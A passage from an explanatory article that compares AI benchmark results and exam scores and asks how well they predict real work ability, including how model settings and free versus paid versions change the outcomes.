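| GDPval, wins or ties | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified, tasks on a computer desktop | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across several programs | 46.3% | 54.6% |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts on the web | 65.8% | 82.7% |

The model that outscored every applicant to the University of Tokyo failed more than half of a set of computer tasks, many of them routine office work, while GPT-5.4 failed only a quarter.

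Even GDPval resembles an exam in that each task comes with clear instructions and most of what the model needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that as models improve on such tests, they should also become more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole job.

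One of the other tests they review, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test two months before GPT-5.2 came out, and the best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Exam scores were already high when agents could do almost none of this work, so those scores were a poor guide to agents' ability to do it. The later rise does support Endo's point about speed.

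### Which version of ChatGPT

A score also depends on the particular model and its settings. OpenAI raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on OSWorld-Verified from 64.7 to 74.0 percent by using an option that keeps images at their original resolution.

People who use the free version of ChatGPT may get much less than LifePrompt's results suggest. In the uncontrolled Korean newspaper test, the free version missed 14 of the 46 mathematics questions, while the paid Claude Opus 5.5 missed none. Jung reports that only two of those 14 answers were wrong. ChatGPT marked the other 12 as unconfirmed, so 32 of its 34 definite answers were correct. For someone checking homework, an answer marked as unconfirmed is much less harmful than a wrong one presented as certain.

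Price alone doesn't explain the difference, since the free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 44 of the 46 right. It left one question blank because it couldn't read a graph in the PDF file, and got one wrong. The formulas were garbled for Claude too, but it converted the pages to images and worked from those. It ran at a high effort setting and checked two probability answers by running code.
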